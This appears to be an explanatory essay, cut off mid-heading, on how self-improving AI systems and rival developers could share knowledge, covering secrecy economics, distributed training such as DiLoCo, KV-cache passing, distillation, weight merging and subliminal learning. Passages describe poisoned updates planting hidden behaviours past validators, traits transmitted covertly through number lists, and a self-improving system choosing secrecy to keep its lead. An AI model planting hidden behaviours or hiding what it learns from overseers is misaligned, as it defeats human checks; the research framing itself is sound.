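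Faster progress alone doesn't lead to secrecy. If a finding helps its holder make later discoveries sooner, it can do the same for a partner, so R rises along with D. The choice depends mainly on whether rivals would catch up without help. Suppose that R, the gain from trading, is 100 and that exclusive possession is worth 10 a month. If rivals would reach the finding in four months, D, the value of the exclusivity given up, is 40 and trading is worthwhile. If the holder can keep using its head start to make another advance before rivals catch up, the advantage never ends and D passes 100 after ten months.

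A system that expects this should stop sharing while its lead is still small, as the aerospace engineers did before anyone had won the contract. Partners that see it coming should stop too, because their next exchange may be the last. Shulman argued in 2008 that a leader may be unable to keep the proceeds of a sale, which is another reason for the system to keep its knowledge secret.

Sharing should also stop when partners have nothing useful to return. Von Hippel noticed that large, innovative companies such as IBM, Kraft and Procter & Gamble worked hard to stop their employees from trading know-how, while smaller producers of the same goods seemed less strict. The larger companies may have felt they already had all the know-how they needed. An even trade could also reduce their relative lead. If a leader with 40 findings and a rival with 10 each give the other 10, they end up with 50 and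 20, so the leader has two and a half times as many findings as its rival instead of four times as many. This counts against trading only if the leader wants to stay ahead as well as improve.

An experiment with people and a learning program shows how unevenly the two sides of an exchange can contribute. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes a game in which the best strategy required players to accept early losses to reach larger rewards later. Only one of 600 people playing without the program's help discovered it, while the program found it in less than five minutes. In 9 of the 15 populations that had included the program, people learned the strategy in every human generation. People gained a great deal, but they had nothing comparable to teach the program. The program also had nothing to lose by being copied, whereas a system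 competing with those it taught would.

A self-improving AI system can still gain from trading know-how with a weaker partner that works on different problems. The steelmakers looked for people who could return something of similar value, and a specialist may do that even if it is worse at research overall. But fewer such trades remain worthwhile if the system's own research improves faster than its ability to absorb others' results.

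Other parts of the steel case apply less well to AI. Individual engineers decided whom to help for their own reasons, such as wanting a rival company to hire them one day. An AI company can restrict whom its agents contact and record every message, so its agents may share less than engineers with telephones did. Engineers also built trust over years of small favors, but a self-improving system could change so much between two exchanges that its past honesty would be weak evidence of what it will do next.

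Arrow's buyer can't inspect a finding before paying because a person can't agree to forget what he has seen. An AI buyer could send a copy of itself to inspect the finding on an isolated computer, report only whether it was worth the price, and be deleted if the sale fell through. The buyer would learn almost nothing else. But both sides would have to trust that computer, and a buyer that went ahead could still resell the finding.

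## One training run spread over distant data centres

Machines that train one AI model together hold the same weights and serve the same goal, so they lack the rivalry that limited sharing between steel firms. They are a good test of how much bandwidth one learning system needs, because the links between them are almost the only limit on the system.

### From chip memory to home internet

The table gives rough speeds and one-way delays for the links that a training run could use in 2026.

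| Link | Bits per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A chip and its own memory | 154 trillion | Under 1 microsecond |
| Chips in one rack | 12 trillion | About 3 microseconds |
| Racks in one data center | 1.8 trillion | About 10 microseconds |
| Data centers 2,000 km apart | 2 to 5 billion | At least 10 milliseconds |
| Uploading from a home | 60 million | Tens of milliseconds |

The first three speeds are for a single Rubin GPU and come from the current specification of the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 such chips. The specification's figures for the rack and the network count both directions together, so the table shows half of each. The speed between data centers is what Google DeepMind had for an experiment described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The home speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

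NVIDIA's specification lists no delays, so the 3-microsecond figure comes from a forum post, *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*, which reports a test of eight previous-generation chips combining an eight-byte message. The delays for memory, the network and homes are typical values. The speed of light in glass fiber, about 200 km per millisecond, sets the minimum delay between data centers.

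The largest drop by far comes where data leaves the building, with speed falling by a factor of several hundred and delay growing a thousandfold. The real drop in speed is larger still, because all the chips at a site share the link to other sites, whereas the first three rows show the speed each chip has to itself. Companies can narrow the gap with dedicated fiber and better equipment. NVIDIA claims its newest networking gear for this purpose raises throughput between sites by a factor of 1.9.

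### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training a large model means repeating one step up to several hundred thousand times. Each worker, a group of chips with its own copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and calculates how to change every weight so that the model predicts that text better. The workers wait for the slowest to finish, then average their changes so that they all start the next step with identical weights. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update one another several times a second.

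Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and a full update takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending the update between NVIDIA's previous-generation chips, over a link that runs at 1.8 terabytes per second, would take about 0.1 seconds. Over an internet link of one gigabit per second, it would take 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes. If the computing in each step took five seconds (an invented figure), chips connected over the internet would be idle 99.7% of the time.

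If the workers exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the 1,600 seconds average out to 3.2 seconds a step, and the chips spend 61% of their time computing.

This arithmetic is simplified. The 1.8-terabyte rate again counts both directions, so the one-way rate is about half that. In a real cluster, though, many chips send their own parts of the update at once, which makes the fast end faster than in the example. When eight sites average their updates by passing them around a ring, each must send 1.75 times the size of the update. The example also ignores latency, but 10 milliseconds hardly matters beside 1,600 seconds. For large training runs in general, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data becomes a limit at 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, and that latency becomes a hard limit only at a thousand times as many.

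The biggest assumption is that a model learns as well when its copies exchange updates so rarely. That needs experiments.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested a method that does this. Its name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, and it works as follows:

1. Every worker starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each worker trains its copy for H steps (usually 500) without contacting the others, and ends with weights θᵢ.
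3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get the difference θ − θᵢ.
4. The k workers average their differences: Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
5. An "outer" update uses Δ to change the shared weights θ.
6. Every worker replaces its own weights with the new θ, and the cycle begins again.

For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two workers end with 0.90 and 0.80, the average difference is 0.15. Subtracting it gives 0.85, the average of the two results. Douillard and colleagues found that this simple version performed poorly. They got better results from an outer update with momentum, which also moves the weight some way in the direction of earlier updates. If the weight had been falling for several rounds, it would end below 0.85.

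The models had only 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights trained normally for 24,000 steps, and eight workers then continued training it for another 64,000. The table compares the result with those of other ways to continue the training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

| Method | Exchanges | Time | Perplexity |
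|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | None | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, ordinary training | 64,000 | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 128 | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times the steps | None | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training on the same amount of text, with 500 times less communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Training the workers on different kinds of text instead of similar text also made little difference.

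Adding more workers helped less and less. Going from 8 to 64 workers lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although the 64 workers used eight times as much text and computing. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. From its results, Epoch AI calculates that using eight workers instead of one is like losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a centralized one to produce an equally good model.

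### Training that doesn't wait

The original method sends the whole model all at once while the workers sit idle. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times as training continues. In the example above, 500 steps take 2,500 seconds, so a 1,600-second transfer could run entirely in the background.

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all the workers to keep pace, so one broken machine can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever workers are ready, gives more weight to workers that have processed more text, and sends the merged result back. A worker that drops out for a while catches up when it returns.

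The researchers simulated training a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centers. Ordinary training needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84. Part of this reduction came from rounding each number in the update from 16 bits to 4, which barely affected the model. Rounding to 2 bits raised its prediction error by 32%.

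They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one broke down every 26 seconds. The system still did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop broken chips and carry on. Douillard's figure of 27% in Google's announcement is for ordinary training that couldn't do this.

Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training on real models of up to 9 billion weights. The largest model averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on tests with images, against 56.2. The image scores were slightly lower at all three sizes tested, so the match may not be perfect.

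Google then trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links, but the researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning ordinary training over such distances would reserve more bandwidth first. The model also trained about as fast as it would have in a single data center, which is more informative because it shows that distance barely slowed the run.

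Large developers may want to spread a training run over distant data centres mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It predicts that developers will build sites of several gigawatts each before they try anything like this.

### Runs over the public internet

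*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a company that spreads a run over its own data centers from a community that trains a model over the internet. Community runs have slower links, and their participants join and leave. The table compares three community runs. Its last column uses the common rule that training takes about six calculations per weight per token. A token is a word or part of a word.

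| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 per round | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 | 2.6 × 10²² |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run spread over distant data centres. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, or 30 steps, and then took 70 seconds on average to exchange updates. They uploaded at no more than 110 megabits per second and downloaded at no more than 500. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size of Covenant-72B, had needed 8.3 minutes for each exchange.

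The difference came largely from compression. Each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096 in its update, rounded to 2 bits, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. It stored whatever it left out and added most of it to the next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This is probably an important reason why 2 bits sufficed here when they did so much damage in Google's tests.

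Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as many tokens, and the two models learned from different data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the slow links. Still, strangers on ordinary connections can now train a model about as good as one a large company built in 2023.

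Each participant in that run needed at least eight high-end GPUs, which excludes nearly all home users. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained mostly on consumer GPUs over 40 days. Its software splits the model's layers among machines, so a participant doesn't need enough memory for the whole model. The machines pass intermediate results to each other, which suits large models better than small ones. Doubling a model's width doubles the data the machines must pass but quadruples the computing, so communication takes a smaller share of the time. Training was 63% as efficient as in a data centre.

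Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will limit training over the internet any time soon. In late 2025 it estimated that better compression alone would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. Training it would take about 64 times as much computing, because a larger model also needs more text. Epoch thinks finding enough chips will be harder. The largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years.

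Based on comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, though it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model like GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment cost about $30 billion, which would pay for a data center able to train a leading model of 2025. The upper figure is a weak guide because Bitcoin pays its participants directly, and a training network would need a comparable source of income.

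### Checking work from strangers

A company can trust its own data centers, but participants in an open run may cheat. They might submit random numbers, copy another participant's update to collect a reward without doing the work, or try to damage the model. In the import test, these risks add to the effort of checking.

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to check participants' updates. A validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, applies a participant's update, and measures again. A useful update should improve the predictions. To detect copying, the validator also compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on text chosen at random. Training on the assigned text should help more with that text, so an update that helps more with the random text earns a negative score.

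Doing all this for every update would take too much computing, so the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking of them all. It runs quicker checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date. Up to 20 of the best-scoring updates go into the average. The system scales each update by its size relative to the median, so nobody can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

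These checks catch laziness and crude sabotage well. They are weaker against a participant whose update improves the predictions but also plants a hidden behavior, since the sample of text may never trigger it. Scaling each update limits its effect, but a group of participants working together could have a larger one.

Open runs also have to give people a reason to join. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, so a person who contributed nothing gets the same model as someone who ran expensive chips for weeks. The organizers therefore rewarded useful contributions through a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

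Some kinds of training require less from outside contributors. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group of machines trained a model with 32 billion weights on those attempts. A program scored each attempt. The attempts could come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so a slow connection didn't delay the run.

### When separate copies are one system

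If a system's boundary lies where bandwidth drops sharply, eight data centers connected by ordinary internet links are eight systems. But when they train with DiLoCo, they learn as one system, because each exchange gives every copy of the model what the others have learned. Engineers can therefore move the boundary by changing how the copies train, without changing the network.

DiLoCo's copies learn separately, like the two identical AIs in Yudkowsky's apple example, and they learn quite different things. In Google's experiments, the changes that different copies made between exchanges were nearly at right angles, so they had almost no direction in common. The average of 16 such changes is only a quarter as long as each one, so Google's researchers average the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 copies, this raised a small model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5,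 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

Merging works because the copies start each round from the same weights and don't have long to drift apart. Douillard and colleagues got worse results as they lengthened the time between exchanges, up to 2,000 steps, and they consider a single merge at the end of training inferior to regular merges. The copies therefore seem to need regular exchanges to stay compatible, though they needn't match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces full synchronization with partial mixing, which keeps the differences between copies small without eliminating them.

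Slow links are a more serious problem when a single copy of a model runs across several sites. Covenant-72B has 80 layers, which must run one after another to produce each token. If two data centers 2,000 km apart held alternate layers, the signal would have to cross between them 80 times per token, which would take at least 0.8 seconds whatever the bandwidth. If each held half of the layers in one block, the signal would cross only twice, which would take 20 milliseconds. DiLoCo avoids this delay by giving each site a complete copy of the model.

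A self-improving system could spread its training over distant sites connected by slow links and still learn as one system, as long as its copies exchange updates regularly, so it wouldn't need a single enormous data center. Two rivals could use the same links, but their models would have no common starting point from which to average their changes, and each rival would have to trust that the other's updates were honest.

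## Language models that exchange text, internal states or weights

Rival developers can exchange what their models have learned, though not by averaging weights as the copies in one training run do. One model can send text to another, or send the internal numbers it computed while reading. Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, or try to merge two models after training. Text and internal numbers help with the task at hand but have no lasting effect unless the receiver stores them. Training and merging have lasting effects because they change the receiver's weights.

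### How much a token and a state can hold

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). If the internal state from which a model predicts that token consists of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, it can hold about 131,000 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many.

A state's capacity is only an upper limit on the useful information it carries. Many different states lead to the same next token, and small differences in a state's numbers often have no effect. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one state of a model with 8 billion weights can express as much as 377 tokens of text. That figure matches a state whose 4,096 numbers each take one of three distinguishable values, which is about 1.6 bits per number instead of 16. This lower estimate still depends on an assumption about how states encode concepts,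 and a model may store much less in a state than the estimate allows.

A model computes its internal states entirely from its weights and the text it has read. If the receiver is an exact copy of the sender and has read the same text, it could compute the same states itself, so receiving them saves computation but adds no information. The receiver can learn something new only if the sender has read something different or has different weights.

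Text is also slow to produce, because models write it one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a small model took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, or about 1,000 bits per second even if every token carried its full 17 bits. The receiving model read those tokens and the question in 32 milliseconds, so writing was the bottleneck and a faster network would not have helped.

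### Passing states between copies

Every layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses those tokens' values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Most experiments on exchanging internal states pass this cache from one model to another.

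A cache is much larger than the text it comes from. In a model with 36 layers and 1,024 numbers in each list, the cache takes up about 1.2 million bits per token. Sending a cache for 1,000 tokens would take about an eighth of a second over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but 20 seconds over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The method therefore suits agents in one data center better than agents connected over the internet.

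Zou and colleagues built a system called LatentMAS, in which copies of one model work on a question in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The first copy reads the question. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its last internal state back in as the next input, after a small matrix has adjusted the state to resemble ordinary input.
2. It repeats this up to 80 times, which takes the place of reasoning in words.
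3. It hands its cache to the next copy, which places it in front of its own.
4. The last copy writes the answer as text.

None of this needs training, because copies of one model use the same internal format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model with 14 billion weights.

| Test | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
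| School math (GSM8K) | 83.7 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 76.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |

Across nine tests and several model sizes, agents that passed caches beat a single agent by 14.6% on average, but beat agents that passed text by only 2.8%. Most of the improvement came from having four agents work on the question, which also took more computing than a single attempt. Speed is a stronger argument for caches, since the agents that passed them finished about four times as fast as those that passed text.

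Later systems are designed to send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of only one layer, chosen to suit the task. *Agent Primitives*, like LatentMAS, uses only agents that run on the same model.

### Connecting different models

If two models differ, the receiver can't use the sender's cache directly, so Fu and colleagues trained a connector to translate it. Both models read the same question, the connector combines their caches, and the receiver adds the result to its own cache. A switch in each layer controls whether to use the addition. The researchers trained only the connector, on 500,000 general examples, and left both models' weights unchanged.

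The main pair was Qwen3-0.6B as receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender, two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The connector had 478 million weights, nearly as many as the sender. The table shows the receiver's average score on four multiple-choice tests.

| Setup | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver after further training, no sender | 41.5 |
| Sender's analysis as text | 42.6 |
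| Connector, with a second copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4 |
| Connector, with the other model as sender | 48.0 |

The connector raised the score by 11 points, to over 5 points above the score with text. But replacing the other model with a second copy of the receiver still raised the score by 9.5 points, so the other model's different knowledge can account for only about 1.5 points of the gain. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the researchers trained the connector but did not train either model to write or use better messages.

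The receiver still needed its own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translation of the sender's cache, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

Each connector works for one pair of models in one direction, so ten models would need 90. A shared format could reduce this to 20, with one translator into the format and one out of it for each model. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) trains such a format. The number of routes through the format still grows quickly, from four for two models to nine for three, counting routes from a model back to itself. But in tests on three models, training on a few routes at a time was enough, and for some directions it worked better than training on more.

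### Whether the receiver uses the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the content of a message helped, so Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave receivers the wrong caches in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* In one task, the sending copy in LatentMAS read four invented facts that paired names with code words. The receiving copy saw only a code word and had to pick the matching name. With the right cache, an 8-billion-weight model got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. With a cache made from irrelevant facts, it got 23 to 25% right, about what guessing would give.

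The result was very different on standard tests, where the receiver could already see the question. A cache from another question worked almost as well as the right one. In the main models, the two scores differed by no more than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for one from another question lowered the score by only 0.4. A normal cache may help whatever its subject, or a blank one may disrupt the receiver.

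Zhang and Emu (2026) found in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that content mattered more on harder math problems. For a model with 4 billion weights, passing a cache raised the score by 15 points. A cache from another problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 came from the content. For a model twice that size, most of the gain remained with a cache from another problem. They also cite experiments in which compressed caches did as well as full ones, further evidence that much of a cache's capacity goes unused.

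Cheng and colleagues also tested the connector released with *Cache-to-Cache* and detected no transfer of facts that only the sender knew. During the connector's training, both models always read the same text, so it never had to carry a fact that one of them lacked, which may explain the result. A connector trained with facts given only to the sender might do better.

Copies of one model can therefore exchange internal states without training and with little loss. But this helps mainly when the sender has information that the receiver lacks, and a short text can often convey it too.

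### Distillation

Distillation gives the receiver a lasting skill. Developers collect a teacher model's answers to many prompts and train a student model to imitate them. The student needs only text, so the two models can have completely different designs. Rivals can also distill a model they can query without seeing its weights, and AI companies try to prevent them from doing this.

The student learns more from each example if it also gets the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the teacher continues "She drank a cup of" with "tea" at 70%, "coffee" at 20% and "water" at 10%. The text contains only the word the teacher chose, while the probabilities also show what else would have been reasonable. Training then reduces

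−Σ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The value is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Exchanging probabilities requires more compatibility than exchanging text, because both models must divide text into the same tokens. To work around this, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared only the tokens in both vocabularies. They also had the student model write the text and the teacher model score it, so that the student got feedback on its own output.

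When a teacher model is distilled into a student with a different architecture, the student has to learn everything again. Suppose the student has 8 billion weights and trains on a billion tokens of the teacher's output. At six calculations per weight per token, that takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or about 33 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion a second. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take 10,000 times as long. In the import test, distillation replaces most of the computation needed for rediscovery with a much smaller amount for translation, which a faster link would hardly reduce.

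Distillation is also incomplete. The student learns how the teacher behaves on the prompts the developers chose, so it usually won't learn skills that those prompts don't require.

### Merging weights

Merging needs no examples and almost no computing. If two teams start from the same weights θ₀ and train one copy on law (θ_L) and the other on medicine (θ_M), they can add both changes to the original:

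θ = θ₀ + (θ_L − θ₀) + (θ_M − θ₀).

The result often has a good share of both skills, provided neither copy has moved too far from θ₀.

Without a shared starting point, merging can fail even if the two networks compute the same function. Suppose network A has two internal units. The first holds the input x, the second holds y, and the output is 3 times the first plus the second, or 3x + y. Network B's first unit holds y, its second holds x, and its output is the first plus 3 times the second, which is also 3x + y. If we average the weights, both units hold (x + y)/2 and each is multiplied by 2 in the output, so the merged network computes 2x + 2y instead of 3x + y.

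The units in a 1,000-unit layer can be arranged in more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders, and nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same one. Software can sometimes reorder one network's units to match the other's before merging. But the networks may also have learned different units, and reordering can't fix that.

Merging weights makes it easy for a self-improving system to send out copies to learn different things and then combine the results. The system would lose that option whenever it adopted a new architecture, because it could no longer merge with copies of its earlier version.

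### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that distillation can also pass on traits that the training text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
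2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a student on those answers. It started from the same model as the teacher but did not get the instruction.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned one rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But the share was only 12.9% when the researchers tested the same student without the standard opening line from its training that identified it as Qwen.

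The usual explanation comes from how a network learns. Let d be the small change in the starting weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an unrelated prompt, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student begins with the same starting weights and takes a step that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is ηJᵀJd, where η sets its size. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

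d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. If the teacher's change affects the numbers at all, imitating those numbers moves the student's weights partly in the same direction.

For example, suppose an output rises by 2 for each unit increase in weight a and by 1 for each unit increase in weight b. If the teacher has raised only a, by 0.1, its output rises by 0.2. With η at 0.1, the student raises a by 0.04 and b by 0.02, so it copies part of the teacher's change to a but also changes b, which the teacher left unchanged.

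*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that J is the same for teacher and student because they start from identical weights. With different starting weights, the same change would have different effects in the two networks, and the overlap could be positive, zero or negative. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that even for identical models, the proof covers only the student's first step, whereas real training takes many.

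Tang and colleagues tested how much the two models must share. They used small models and trained the teachers to have their preferences instead of instructing them to. The table shows how often students ended with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group trained on numbers from teachers without that preference. The last column gives the median percentage-point rise in the animal's probability among those successful runs.

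| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows cover one family of models, Pythia, in which transfer was much stronger between models with a shared origin, though traits sometimes passed without one. In a second family, OLMo, transfer was again strongest when teacher and student were the same model, but sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the training text. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, identical models had no consistent advantage.

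Transfer also depends on which model sends and which receives. In the experiments with probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, and these still produced 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had shuffled the numbers from larger models and lost most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

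Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million. For large models, the effect may therefore depend on the training method.

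Subliminal learning makes imported knowledge harder to check. Someone searching the numbers would find no mention of wolves, yet a student model trained on them would still acquire the preference for wolves. The risk appears to be greatest between closely related models, which can also exchange knowledge most easily.

### Whether separate models form the same concepts

Translating between separately trained models would be easy if they ended up with much the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world whatever data they learn from. They found that as models improve, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, even when one model learned from images and the other from text. Jha and colleagues later translated between models that turn sentences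 into lists of numbers, without giving the translator any examples of the same sentence encoded by both models.

Critics reply that the agreement is far from complete and depends on how researchers measure it. Models also learn from overlapping human text, so they may be converging on what people write rather than on the world. When today's models exchange knowledge, the extent of the agreement matters more than the reason for it. The reason would matter more for systems that learned from different sensors or their own experiments.

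Even if two models agreed perfectly on which inputs are similar, the raw internal states of one could still be unusable by the other. Two maps of a city can show the same distances, but if one has north at the top and the other has east, coordinates from one will be wrong on the other. If the models' states differed only by such a rotation, someone could calculate the rotation by running both models on the same examples. About 4,096 suitable examples would be enough for states of 4,096 numbers.

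The internal states of real models differ by more than a rotation. Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two Qwen models lay far apart, and that a small trained network could move one model's caches into the region the other used. But the translated caches filled only part of that region, and the two models tended to answer different questions correctly. *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation* (2025) reports that raw vectors from different models are not interchangeable, but that a trained translator can preserve some of their meaning.

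As the apple example suggests, separately formed concepts are unreadable without translation, but translating them now seems less likely to take immense work. Yudkowsky proposed, as a first step, showing both systems the same things and learning the correspondence. Researchers now do this with 500,000 texts and a modest amount of computing. They haven't shown that such a translator can convey everything one model knows, and the failed test with private facts is a reason to doubt it. Models that learned from human writing already share a language, so they can exchange many conclusions without reading each other's internal states.

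### When several agents do better than one

Dividing a task among agents that can communicate isn't always worthwhile. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, they worked under a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. The table shows how the teams' average success compared with a single agent's, from the worst team design to the best.

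| Task | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents because they can look into regulation, news and company accounts at the same time. With a coordinator, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Planning in Minecraft is harder to split because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team used up its budget on messages, with one agent assigned to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

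Teams generally did worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than 45% of the tasks. Office work was one exception, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and agents that discussed the task as equals succeeded 66.4%. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best design for 87% of the combinations they had set aside for testing. The results for software and command-line work are less certain because the researchers used only 20 tasks for each.

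Mistakes spread further when no agent checked them. Teams whose agents worked separately multiplied errors 17-fold, measured by the extra work the errors caused, compared with about fourfold for teams that communicated only through a coordinator. But teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Larger teams also use more computing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, while total token use kept rising as the team grew. Token use measures efficiency and is a poor guide to how good the applications were.

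A single agent keeps everything it has read in one context, while agents in a team have to compress what they have read into messages. Passing caches instead might lose less information, but it wouldn't help with a task whose steps must happen in order. A self-improving system could therefore gain a lot by dividing a search through many independent ideas among its copies, but much less by dividing one long chain of reasoning.

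## Coding agents that improve alone or in groups

Finding a better design means searching through many independent ideas, so a group of AI agents should be good at it. Researchers have tested this with coding agents, which combine a language model with code that controls how the model works. Some of these agents rewrite their own code, which makes them small self-improving systems. In some experiments, each agent learns only from its own ancestors, and in others it also learns from its contemporaries.

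### An agent that rewrites its own code

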